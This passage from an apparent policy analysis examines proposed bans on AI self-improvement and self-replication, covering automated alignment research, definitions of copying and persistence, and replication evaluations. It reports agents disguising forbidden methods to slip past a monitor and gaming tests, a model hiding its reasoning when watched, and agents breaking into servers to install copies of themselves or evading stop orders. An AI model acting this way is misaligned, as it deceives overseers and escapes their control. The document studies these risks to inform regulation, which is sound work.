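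A federal law would largely solve the problem of US rivals, and Amodei argues for one because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public. A US law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and getting their government to agree may be difficult. Chinese state media described Amodei's September call for a slowdown as a disguised attempt to contain China, according to Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026).

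If only the United States adopted a waiting period, the effect on its competitive position would depend on the size of its lead, which Amodei says is rarely more than six to twelve months. In the example, a 75-day wait delays the sixth model by about 85 days if older models keep working, which would use up roughly a quarter to a half of such a lead over a year and a half. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, and agrees that the country has room for reasonable precautions. A wait of this length therefore seems sustainable for a while, even if China doesn't join. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any estimate of the American lead.

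## Whether a ban leaves room for AI to do alignment research

Anthropic's waiting period lets a new model do safety research from its first day, but a literal ban on AI improving AI would never allow it. Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend, and much of it consists of changing those systems. A researcher might write new training examples or alter what the training software rewards, which changes the model's weights. An AI that does this work is improving another AI, even if the goal is safety.

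Several developers are counting on AI to do alignment research. In 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, set out to build an automated alignment researcher, and OpenAI wants the automated researcher it plans for 2028 to work on alignment too. A ban meant to last until self-improvement is safe could therefore forbid one of the main ways companies hope to make it safe.

As worded, ControlAI's prohibition makes no exception for alignment research by AI. Its plan is instead to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, which would give human researchers a chance to do the work themselves. The Beijing red line is less strict, since it would allow AI to do alignment research with human approval and assistance.

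### Why safety research might need AI

The usual argument for an exemption is that human alignment researchers are too few and too slow. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe the usual process, in which a person proposes a method, runs the experiment, and checks that the fix works in new situations without making the model less capable. If AI speeds up capabilities research while people still do alignment research at the old pace, alignment research falls behind. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asks whether models that already help to build their successors could give alignment researchers the same help. Amodei adds that AI will likely be among the best tools for defending against other AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously.

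In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would build a similar preference into regulation. If automated research passed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, but they would want a slowdown to take this form.

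A complete ban would slow capabilities research too, which weakens the argument that alignment researchers need AI to keep pace. If nobody may use AI to improve AI, human alignment researchers only have to keep up with human capabilities researchers. An exemption for alignment research then matters most if alignment is the harder problem, or if some developers ignore the ban.

Suppose that, without AI, people advance capabilities by one step a year but do only half the alignment research needed to make that step safe. Under a complete ban, alignment falls behind by half a step each year. If AI triples the pace of alignment research alone, alignment advances by 1.5 steps a year. If a quarter of the additional work also helps capabilities, they advance by 1.25 steps, so alignment advances faster. If more than half of it helps capabilities, alignment falls behind again, though more slowly than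 under the complete ban unless all of it does.

The numbers are invented, but they show why supporters of a ban can disagree about the exemption. The exemption can improve the balance between safety and capability, but AI would advance faster than under a complete ban. That may be acceptable to supporters who mainly fear misaligned AI, but not to those who think society can't cope with the pace.

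### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic and researchers in its fellowship programme published experiments on automated alignment research in 2026. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), published in March, presents an agent that reduces faults such as political bias in language models with little human involvement. A study in April examined how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which stands in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. Researchers score this by how much of the gap they close between the weaker model's performance and what the strong model could achieve if trained on correct answers. Jengar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* that human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97% in five days for $18,000.

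The August study by Chen and his co-authors covers more ground. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten common faults to fix in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), and giving in to jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

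1. The agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results.
2. It chooses a training method and writes a short paper about it before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, checks the code. It rejects methods that use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. Separate software scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents to see.

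The score on each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests for each fault using the geometric mean, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one test. They also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

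For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and tested.

The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they mostly worked in Petri, a tool in which an AI holds adversarial conversations to provoke bad behaviour.

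Chen and colleagues estimated that each agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips for training, while they paid the human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person working eight hours.

But each person had only one attempt, while the agents could learn from their failures. The winning automated method was also the best of roughly 150, so some of its score is probably luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also acknowledge that researchers at leading companies might have more time and resources to find better ideas. A fairer comparison would have given people the same tests and let them try again.

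The study also covers only faults that someone already knows how to measure. A version that Chen and colleagues published on Anthropic's blog has a more confident title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's term, "well-characterized" failures, fits the evidence better. Nobody tested whether the repairs last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally go through.

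In a smaller experiment, closer to the use companies have in mind, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise that score, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the results on unseen tests.

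A legislature would have trouble deciding whether the main study had "human approval and assistance", because people chose the faults, the tests and the rules, but a copy of Claude approved each method. Agents that started from a researcher's proposal did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so requiring people to contribute ideas could slow this kind of research without improving it.

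### Why the exemption could be dangerous

An agent that can find a training method to reduce deception can probably find one to improve programming. The August study's literature survey, shared results and repeated training runs are not specific to safety. A company could replace the deception tests with programming tests and run almost the same software. Chen and colleagues have also made their code public, as safety researchers often do so that others can check their work.

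Successful alignment research can improve capabilities even if nobody repurposes it. One of the ten faults was reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task as intended. A model that no longer does this should learn more from later training, because it will put less effort into exploiting such flaws. A model that stops making unsupported claims or hiding its uncertainty is both safer and easier to sell.

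An AI doing alignment research may itself cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted a model so that random variation might raise its score. Agents also disguised forbidden methods to get them past the monitor and wrote training data that imitated the tests. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its fault, and that was a lucky resubmission.

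That low number counts only the cheating that the monitors caught. Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and the final review of suspicious cases, so it might have missed a kind of cheating that it was inclined to excuse. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on high scores might tamper with the scoring. Working in teams may make matters worse. According to another study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

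Newer models may also be harder to check. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Such a model might do honest alignment research, but its good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence that the research was honest.

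*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plan could fail even with an honest AI. Much of alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results people can't easily judge, such as deciding whether a body of evidence shows that a model is safe. The AI could make a systematic mistake that neither it nor its human supervisors notice. The developer would then train the next model, confident that it was aligned. That would be worse than finding no solution, because a developer who knows the research has failed can stop.

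Suppose, in the earlier example, that a third of the AI-assisted alignment results were wrong and nobody knew. Real progress would be one step a year instead of 1.5. Alignment would fall behind capabilities, which advance by 1.25 steps a year, while everyone believed it was ahead.

Chen and colleagues accept much of this argument. They chose faults that already had tests, partly because Bowkis and his co-authors had warned about research that people must judge for themselves. They expect harder faults to appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each experiment much slower. Capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get, might then progress faster than alignment research even with the exemption.

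### Exempting work by its purpose

Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts research whose purpose is alignment or security. The rule therefore doesn't hold safety researchers back, but somebody has to decide what the research is for. Amodei suggests in his essay that an outside evaluator could judge this, but according to Tech Trenches he doesn't say that anyone will log or check which jobs used the new model.

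A legislature could also create this exemption by accident. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University, defines AI research and development as work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. A ban that copied this definition would exempt alignment research without mentioning it, and companies would have a strong incentive to describe their projects as alignment.

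An exemption for safety research would also leave companies room to make their models more capable. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, for example, one model is trained on another's grades. Suppose a new model grades millions of answers, giving points for accuracy and for admitting uncertainty. The company could honestly call this safety training and still end up with a more capable product. Even the August study treats following instructions as a capability, although an aligned model has to follow instructions too. A regulator could ask whether a project's main benefit is safety, but would often have to rely on the company's answer.

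Interpretability tools, which help people see what is happening inside a model, can later be used for other purposes. Suppose an AI makes a tool that identifies which training examples taught a model to deceive. The same tool might also find examples that taught the model nothing, and the company could leave those out to make the next training run cheaper. To enforce a rule based on purpose, regulators would have to monitor the tool for as long as the company used it.

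The exemption works best for automated red-teaming, in which an AI attacks a model to find its faults. The purpose is usually obvious, and the company can show what the AI found.

### Exempting only tests and tools

A stricter rule would let AI produce tests, monitoring software and interpretability tools, but not training methods or training data. People would have to make any changes to the model themselves. This rule is attractive because people can check many of the permitted products directly. For example, they can check an AI-written test for deception by training a small model to deceive and seeing whether the test detects it.

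annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes something close to this for new models. A developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. For a fixed number of days, starting at ten and perhaps rising to 90, it could use that version internally only for safety testing. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, such as when a harmful model was already causing damage and the new one could counter it. On a plain reading, the new model couldn't do alignment research during the wait, which Anthropic's rule would allow.

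A permanent rule of this kind would forbid the whole August study, because its agents produced trained models. It would also forbid reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The rule would remove the most direct way for an untrustworthy AI to influence its successor, but it would also prevent the work that we have the best evidence AI can help with.

The rule is too permissive in the case of the interpretability tool that speeds up training, because the tool is on the permitted list regardless of what else it can do. The legislature could also limit how companies use such tools, but it would then have to judge purposes again.

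Red-teaming raises a similar problem. An AI could write thousands of successful attacks, and an employee could put them straight into the next model's training data. Tests can also become training targets, as Petri did when Sonnet 5 worked on the early version of Opus. A developer that trains against a test can no longer treat a good score on it as independent evidence.

### Exempting only older models

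AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests making companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model finishes training before they use it for AI research. A legislature could allow alignment research on the same terms and keep the ban on everything else. Nine months would leave time for a review as long as METR's review of Anthropic's July models, and for the developer to act on the findings.

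The Sonnet 5 experiment gives some support to this design, because a weaker model did useful alignment work on a stronger one. But the models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a model nine months behind might do much worse. It could rate a newer model's flawed answers highly because it failed to detect the flaws. When red-teaming, it might miss attacks that a current model would find easily.

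An age limit doesn't solve the problem of mixed purposes, since an older model could still invent a training method that improves capabilities. Like a waiting period, it does slow the self-improvement loop and give people more time to find a model's bad behavior, though they may still miss it.

| Work | Exempt by purpose | Only tests and tools | Only older models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI grades answers to train a new model | Allowed if the training is for safety | Forbidden | Allowed with an older grader |
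| AI builds an interpretability tool that also speeds up training | Allowed for safety; using it to speed up training is forbidden | Allowed, unless the law also limits its use | Allowed if an older model builds it |
| AI searches for a model's faults | Allowed | Allowed, but AI may not turn the results into training data | Allowed, but an older model may miss some faults |
| The August study | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed once Claude Opus 4.8 is old enough |

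A legislature could combine the last two designs. The newest models would be allowed to help only with tests and monitoring, while older ones could also develop training methods to correct faults that outsiders can measure with their own tests. Humans would have to approve each method before anyone used it on a frontier model.

This combination would permit, after a delay, most of what the August study shows AI can do. It would leave the vague, hard-to-judge questions to human researchers, who would get the least help with what is probably the hardest part of alignment. That is a reasonable tradeoff while nobody can reliably check an AI's answers to those questions.

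## What counts as self-replication and unsupervised persistence

A ban on AI that copies itself can't forbid all copying, because companies run their models by copying them. A popular model may need thousands of instances at noon and a few hundred at three in the morning. Ordinary cloud software starts and stops them as demand changes, without anyone approving each one. Agents also launch other agents. For example, a coding agent with a large job might start ten others, give each part of the program, and combine the results. If "self-replication" included every copy that no person had individually approved, a company with a popular chatbot would break the law thousands of times a day.

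The ban is meant to keep shutdown orders effective, so the important question is who can still switch off a copy. That depends on what the agent copied and where the copy runs.

### Four kinds of copying

Extra instances on the operator's own servers are the easiest to stop, because the operator has a list of them and can shut them all down with one command. The main risk is an instance missing from the list. An agent with access to the servers might start one, and the operator would have to find it before stopping it.

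Sub-agents on a hosted model, which a company runs on its own machines and customers use over the internet, are almost as easy to stop. To create a sub-agent, an agent sends the model new instructions and an access key, which works like a password, without moving any weights. The customer can stop the parent agent, and the host can cancel the key, which cuts off every sub-agent that uses it. But if an agent built on Claude calls one of OpenAI's models, OpenAI, not Anthropic, has to cut off the sub-agent.

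An agent can also copy its scaffold to another computer while the model stays where it is. A scaffold and its notes may take up only a few megabytes, so the agent could put them on a rented server in seconds, and the copy would call the same hosted model. The company hosting the model can still disable the copy by cancelling its key, and the server's owner can delete it. Disabling the copy is harder if the agent has collected keys from several AI companies, because each company can cancel only its own and the scaffold can switch to another model. Control software can also keep moving. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Control Failure*, OpenAI's agents used "self-migrating" control software on public cloud services in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

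Copying the weights to machines outside the developer's control is much more serious, because the copy can then run without the developer, who can't see what it is doing or stop it by cancelling a key. Only the people who control those machines, or a government with power over them, can switch it off. European guidelines on reporting AI incidents already treat this kind of copying separately. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, they list "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters" as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. It makes sense for the term to cover both theft and copying by the model itself, since the developer loses control of the weights either way.

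Under two British proposals, the government's power to stop a copy would depend on where the copy is. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would let a minister order a company to stop using a dangerous system that it develops or operates. A company can't obey such an order if the weights are on a computer it doesn't control. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a proposed change to a separate cybersecurity bill, would let a minister order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. That could stop an escaped copy only if the copy was in Britain and someone knew which data centre to close.

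### What existing definitions depend on

METR used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023 for an ability it wanted to test in AI models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) draws on METR's work and lists what a system would have to do without human help: earn money, acquire computing resources, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt to changing circumstances or security measures.

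The need to earn money makes this definition hard to meet. Suppose a model has two trillion weights of one byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a copy would need at least 25 chips to hold the weights. At $3 an hour for each chip, the copy would cost $1,800 a day to run. If it earned $2,000 a day, it could continue indefinitely and save up for another copy. If it earned $1,500, it would lose $300 a day, and $9,000 of stolen money would keep it going for 30 days.

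That difference matters when estimating how far an escaped system could spread. It is much less useful in a law, because both copies would be out of control for at least a month, and the one with less money could do a great deal of damage in that time. A copy on hacked servers wouldn't need to earn anything. METR designed its concept to measure a danger, and a legislature that copied it into a statute would exempt most of the early cases it would want to stop.

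METR's later account of "rogue replication" adds that the copies operate outside anyone's control and evade attempts to shut them down. Supporters of a ban fear this outcome most, but a prohibition that applied only once copies were resisting shutdown would come too late.

Scientists and campaigners have mostly based their red lines on authorisation instead. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, the Beijing statement of 2024, requires explicit human approval and assistance for both copying and self-improvement. It covers exact copies and also new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". Without the broader wording, an agent could change a few of its weights and claim that the result was not a copy. But an agent that writes instructions for a sub-agent on an equally capable model has arguably created a new system of similar ability, so the red line might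 also cover routine programming work unless the customer's general instructions count as approval.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* offers a similar rule as an example, without endorsing it. It would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Unlike the Beijing statement, it doesn't require human assistance as well. But both rules apply to what a system can do, which depends heavily on its access. A model that can't reach its own weights file can't copy it, however clever it is. The same model may gain the forbidden ability within seconds if an engineer gives it access to the file and an internet connection. The World Economic Forum (2025) avoids this difficulty by treating "unauthorized self-replication" as a forbidden behaviour, so a system would have to actually copy itself to break the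 rule.

ControlAI has no consistent definition. Its regulator brief does not define "unauthorised replication". The brief's breakout rule depends on where the regulator lets a system operate, so the developer's permission would not always be enough.

ControlAI's British bill would restrict the development of skills related to replication, including breaking into computer systems and obtaining enough money to buy infrastructure, but it doesn't mention replication itself. Those skills resemble parts of METR's concept, and a developer who controlled them would make escape harder. However, an agent that already had lawful access to its weights and a paid cloud account could copy itself without using either skill. The bill is unlikely to settle the matter, because it is a private member's bill, introduced by a Labour MP. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers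 seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

### Systems that keep running

Unsupervised persistence means that an AI system keeps running or acting after the people responsible for it have stopped watching it or meant it to stop. It doesn't require copying, since a single agent on a single server can persist for years.

A scheduled task is a harmless example of an agent working unwatched. Suppose a small business has an agent sort its invoices at two o'clock every morning. Nobody watches it work, but an employee reads the results at nine and can delete the schedule. A law that required someone to watch every action would needlessly forbid this. Supervision is adequate when someone checks the work often enough and can stop the agent.

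An agent that works for months is harder to judge. A company might ask one to keep a piece of software up to date for half a year. A long task isn't a problem in itself, but over those months the agent will collect notes that affect its behaviour, the software will change, and the employee who assigned the work may move to another job. Someone may still read the agent's weekly reports without knowing why it has access to a particular database. The original approval is then weak evidence of what the agent is doing now.

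People may eventually forget that an agent is running. Suppose a contractor gives an agent the password to a company's payment system, finishes the contract and leaves. The agent keeps checking for new invoices and paying them. It isn't hiding or disobeying an order to stop, and anyone who noticed it could stop it in a minute. The danger comes mostly from the password, which would let the agent keep making mistakes with real money, or let a criminal who took control of the agent steal money.

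An agent that evades a stop order is a different case, because someone has tried to stop it and failed. It might move its scaffold to another server, or arrange for other software to start it again. It could do this without any wish to survive. Grey and Segerie give the example of a system that manages a company's supply chain and resists shutdown at critical times because it can't do its job while off.

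Evasion can be hard to distinguish from ordinary engineering. Cloud software often restarts a program automatically after a crash. If an employee kills an agent's process, the software may treat that as a crash and start the agent again, although the agent did nothing to cause the restart. But an agent that set up the automatic restart itself, perhaps to make its work more reliable, could have made itself harder to stop weeks before anyone tried. Investigators would need to know who set up the restart and whether a proper stop command would have overridden it.

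Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, found a similar range in existing definitions of "loss of control". Some refer to the loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others require that people have no clear path to regaining control. The forgotten payment agent would meet the looser definitions but not the stricter ones. An agent that keeps evading stop orders might meet both. Legislators should treat these cases differently, because a company can avoid forgetting an agent by keeping good records, while an agent that evades stop orders may call for an emergency response.

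The "termination principle", another example from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, is the closest thing to a persistence rule in the proposals. It would prohibit developing AI that people can't immediately terminate once they have lost meaningful control of it. This would cover the agent that evades stop orders, but not the payment agent, which anyone could terminate immediately if they knew it was there. Read literally, the principle might also forbid developers from publishing a model's weights, because nobody can terminate every downloaded copy.

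### Hard cases

The table applies four possible tests to cases of copying and persistence. "Yes" means a ban using that test would cover the case. The "operator" is whoever runs the agent, who may not be the company that developed the model.

| Case | No explicit authorisation | Runs outside the operator's machines | Earns its own running costs | Resists shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud software adds instances at a busy time | No, if a standing instruction counts | No | No | No |
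| A user tells an agent to copy itself to the user's other computer | No | No | No | No |
| A user tells an agent to copy itself to hacked computers | No | Yes | No | Only if the copies evade removal |
| People download and run an open-weight model | No | No, since each person is an operator | No | No, though nobody can recall every copy |
| An agent with blanket permission starts 500 instances in its operator's cloud account | Depends on whether blanket permission is "explicit" | No, if rented machines count as the operator's | No | No |
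| An agent sends its weights to a hacked server on its own initiative | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the copy evades removal |
| A forgotten agent keeps using its password | No, since someone once authorised it | No | No | No |
| An agent evades a stop order | Yes, if the order withdrew permission | Only if it moves elsewhere | Only if it finds its own money | Yes |

The authorisation test works well for an agent that copies itself on its own initiative, but it fails when a criminal tells an agent to spread across hacked computers, because the criminal has given it explicit human authorisation. Other laws would punish the hacking, but a rule about replication should cover this case too. Approval should therefore count only if it comes from people who have authority over both the system and the machines that will run the copy. A customer who uses Claude through a hosted service could allow an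 agent to copy its scaffold to the customer's own server, but couldn't authorise it to copy Claude's weights.

Approval also means little if the agent makes all the decisions. An agent might ask a busy engineer to run a script that uploads the weights to an outside server. ControlAI's bill has a useful test for such cases, although the bill uses it to define the skills it restricts. Under the bill, an AI system acts "independently" even if a person is involved, as long as the person's part is "nominal or perfunctory" or consists only of providing resources, access or execution at the system's direction. A legislature could use the same words in a rule on replication, so that an engineer running the script at the agent's request would not count as approval.

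Open-weight models cause a different difficulty. When a person downloads one, the AI hasn't copied itself, so a ban on self-replication shouldn't apply. But an agent running on such a model could continue on another server without copying its weights there. It could send only its scaffold and notes and have the new server download the model from a public website. A ban that covered only the copying of weights by the agent would be easy to evade this way, so the rule has to cover scaffolds as well.

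Blanket permission is probably the most common of the three problems for an ordinary company. An employee tells an agent to use whatever cloud resources it needs, expecting it to start five or ten instances, and it starts 500. The agent has arguably done as it was told, so working out what it intended would not help much. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concentrates on factors outside the model because researchers still understand too little about how a model's abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. These factors include the setting in which people use a system and the system's "affordances", meaning its resources and opportunities for affecting the world.

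The affordance here is the cloud account, which the operator can limit directly. The employee could allow at most 20 instances, only in the company's own account, until Friday. The limit has to apply to the total, because if each agent may launch ten others, and each of those may launch ten more, three rounds produce 1,110 new agents without any agent exceeding its allowance.

None of the four tests covers the forgotten payment agent with a password, because somebody authorised it, it runs where it should, the company pays its costs, and it doesn't resist. Only a rule that makes approval expire would cover it.

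### A definition that covers most cases

A workable rule could combine authorisation with the limits that blanket permission lacks:

- An AI system replicates without authorisation if it stores or runs a copy of its weights or scaffold, or launches a sub-agent, beyond the number or outside the places that people with authority over both the system and the machines have approved.
- An AI system persists without supervision if it keeps acting after its approval has expired or after someone responsible for it has ordered it to stop.

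Each approval would have an end date and name a person who can stop the system. A person would also have to make the decision, not just carry out the AI's suggestion.

Under this definition, cloud software could freely add instances up to an approved maximum, and a coding agent could launch sub-agents up to its limit. The rule would cover an agent that sent its weights to a hacked server, regardless of who ordered it. It would also cover the payment agent as soon as its approval expired. Companies could partly automate enforcement by giving agents passwords that stop working after, say, 30 days unless someone renews them. A careless manager might renew every password without checking, but an agent that everyone had forgotten would lose access within a month.

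The definition still fails in at least three cases. In one, someone could run an open-weight model on their own machines, approve a million copies until 2100, and never check on them again. The copies would be lawful because that person has authority over the system and the machines. A government could set maximum numbers and durations but would have little chance of enforcing them on private computers.

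An agent could also train a new model to imitate its answers. The new model would have different weights and possibly a different scaffold, so it would not be a copy, but it might behave in much the same way. The Beijing statement covers this case by referring to systems of similar ability. Adding those words to the definition would require a test of similarity and would include much ordinary AI development, since companies often train small models on the answers of larger ones.

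The hardest case to classify is an agent that passes on its task without copying any software. Before it shuts down, an agent could send a message explaining its unfinished task to an agent at another company, which might then carry on with the work. A regulator who read the message might not be able to tell whether it was an ordinary handover note, like one a good employee would leave, or a way to keep the task going after people had ordered it to stop.

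## Why replication became a red line and whether it marks real danger

Researchers tested AI models for self-replication before anyone proposed to ban it. In early 2023 OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, examine GPT-4 before its release. ARC concluded that the model could not yet copy itself and gather money and computing power on its own. The team that ran the test later became METR. It made sense to test replication early, because a developer can always switch off a model that can't keep itself running outside the developer's own servers.

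A year later it had become a political demand. The International Dialogues on AI Safety met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, and 24 experts signed the resulting statement. It listed five red lines: "autonomous replication or improvement", power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the signatories included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs.

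Having signatories from both China and the West helped the idea spread. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, describes its example of a self-replication rule as a consensus of senior Chinese and American scientists. It also cites a forecast that AI might be able to replicate and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027.

Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) traces the changes. Anthropic's safety policy at first treated autonomous replication as a capability that required stronger safeguards. The 2024 version reduced it to a "checkpoint", which did not by itself require those safeguards, and the 2026 version dropped it from the policy's capability thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from the risks it tracks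 to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released. Both frameworks have become weaker on replication, although the Global Call's organisers say company frameworks have started to put red lines on AI behaviour into practice.

### Why the idea appealed

Replication seems easy to define, because a working copy either exists on somebody else's server or doesn't, whereas people could argue for years about whether an AI is too persuasive. A ban also seems unlikely to interfere with ordinary products, since none of them needs a model that sends its own weights to a stranger's computer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief information security officer and the Chinese developer Z.ai all signed the Global Call. The harm from replication might also be permanent. Air and colleagues point out that nobody can contain a spreading agent at a single point, so someone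 has to disable every copy.

Replication is a matter of degree, though. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) grades models on two scales: how well they replicate and how well their copies persist in different computing environments. A model that can start a second copy on a familiar machine may fail on an unfamiliar one. A copy that runs for ten minutes is also much less worrying than one that survives for a year.

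### National law has barely followed

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including Britain, India, Japan and Brazil. It identifies 127 prohibitions in laws, guidance and draft bills up to the end of July 2026. Of these, 90 concern how people use AI, 24 what a system can do, and 13 harmful outcomes. None of the 127 sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

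The only limit on self-replication that Schwab and colleagues describe is in the AI Assessment Framework of New South Wales, an Australian state. The framework also asks for real-time kill switches and asks whether a system can be shut down without resistance. It is mandatory for the state's own agencies, but they are unlikely to be the first to lose control of a frontier model. Elsewhere, the same fear led to quite different rules. Emirati ethics documents say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people, while Indian guidelines require human approval for critical actions.

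Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions are most common where older law, such as criminal or online-safety law, already gave governments a way to impose them. Hacking laws might punish a person who sent a model to break into computers, but they weren't written for a model that does so without being told to. The study excludes the United States, China and all defence rules, so it can't show that no government has such a ban, but it does show that negotiators would have very little existing law to build on. Of the prohibitions they could borrow, 56% don't mention how anyone would detect a violation.

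### The steps from a copy to a lasting danger

For an escaped model to become a lasting danger, it would have to do five things:

1. Obtain its own weights.
2. Find computers that can run them.
3. Pay for those computers, or use them without paying.
4. Avoid removal.
5. Make new copies faster than people delete the old ones.

A model that fails at any of the five steps can't escape. If it had a 60% chance at each step and the chances were independent, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. A model can therefore score well on separate steps and still be unlikely to escape, although its odds are better if it can try repeatedly.

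Early tests mostly covered the simplest part of replication. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published a paper, not yet peer-reviewed, claiming that AI had already "surpassed the self-replicating red line". BGR reports that they gave two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, ten trials in "shutdown avoidance" and "chain of replication" scenarios. Meta's model produced a working copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. The follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), tested thirty models from eight families, each running in software that gave it command-line tools. Air and colleagues report that one mid-sized Alibaba model succeeded in 70% of attempts.

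The main criticism is that the agents already had access to the machine they copied themselves to, and didn't have to break in, earn money or hide. Copying a folder and installing the software to run it takes skill, but many system administrators do it every week. The Beijing red line also allows copying with human approval and assistance. The researchers had set up the machines and asked for the copy, so the experiment arguably never crossed the red line named in the paper's title.

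Another study, *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), tested whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. The agents were given ordinary jobs on a cluster of cloud computers, such as balancing the load or keeping a service running. Air and colleagues report that over half of the models attempted to replicate under pressure. Adding instances is often the right way to handle a heavy load, so the number of attempts alone is a poor measure of danger. The danger depends on whether an agent makes more copies than the job needs or puts them where it shouldn't.

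RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, covered more of the steps. Its tasks involve obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing them elsewhere and persisting there. In 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. A task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, which is a generous measure because a model with only a 7% chance of success on each attempt has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The institute later reported that success on component tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60%. That is rapid progress, but RepliBench never required a model to complete all the steps in one run.

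### Tests in which the agent breaks in first

Air and colleagues, at the nonprofit Palisade Research, combined breaking in and copying in a single test in May 2026. They gave an agent one prompt to break into another server and install a working copy of a model there, then did not intervene. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The table shows results for the first target, including refusals, which Air and colleagues exclude from their success rates.

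| Agent | Model it copied | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 | 6% of 36 | 6% of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 | 81% of 36 | 73% of 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 | 0% of 47 | 0% of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 | 33% of 36 | 15% of 82 |
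| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 | 19% of 47 | 7% of 124 |
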